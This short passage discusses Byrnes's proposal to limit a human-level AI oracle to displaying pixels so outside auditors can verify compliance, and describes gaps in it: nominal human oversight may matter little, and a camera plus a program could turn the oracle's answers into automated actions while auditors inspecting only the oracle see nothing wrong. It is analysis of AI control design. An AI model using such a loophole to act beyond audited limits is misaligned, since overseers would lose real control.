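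Byrnes also wanted a limit that outside auditors could check, so he proposed that an AI with general human-level abilities be allowed only to display pixels on a screen. One commenter objected that people who are nominally in the loop may make little difference in practice. Another gap is that the rule restricts only the oracle. Someone could point a camera at the screen and connect it to a program that reads the probabilities, moves the gates and types the next question. The oracle would still obey the rule, and auditors who inspected only the oracle would find nothing wrong.
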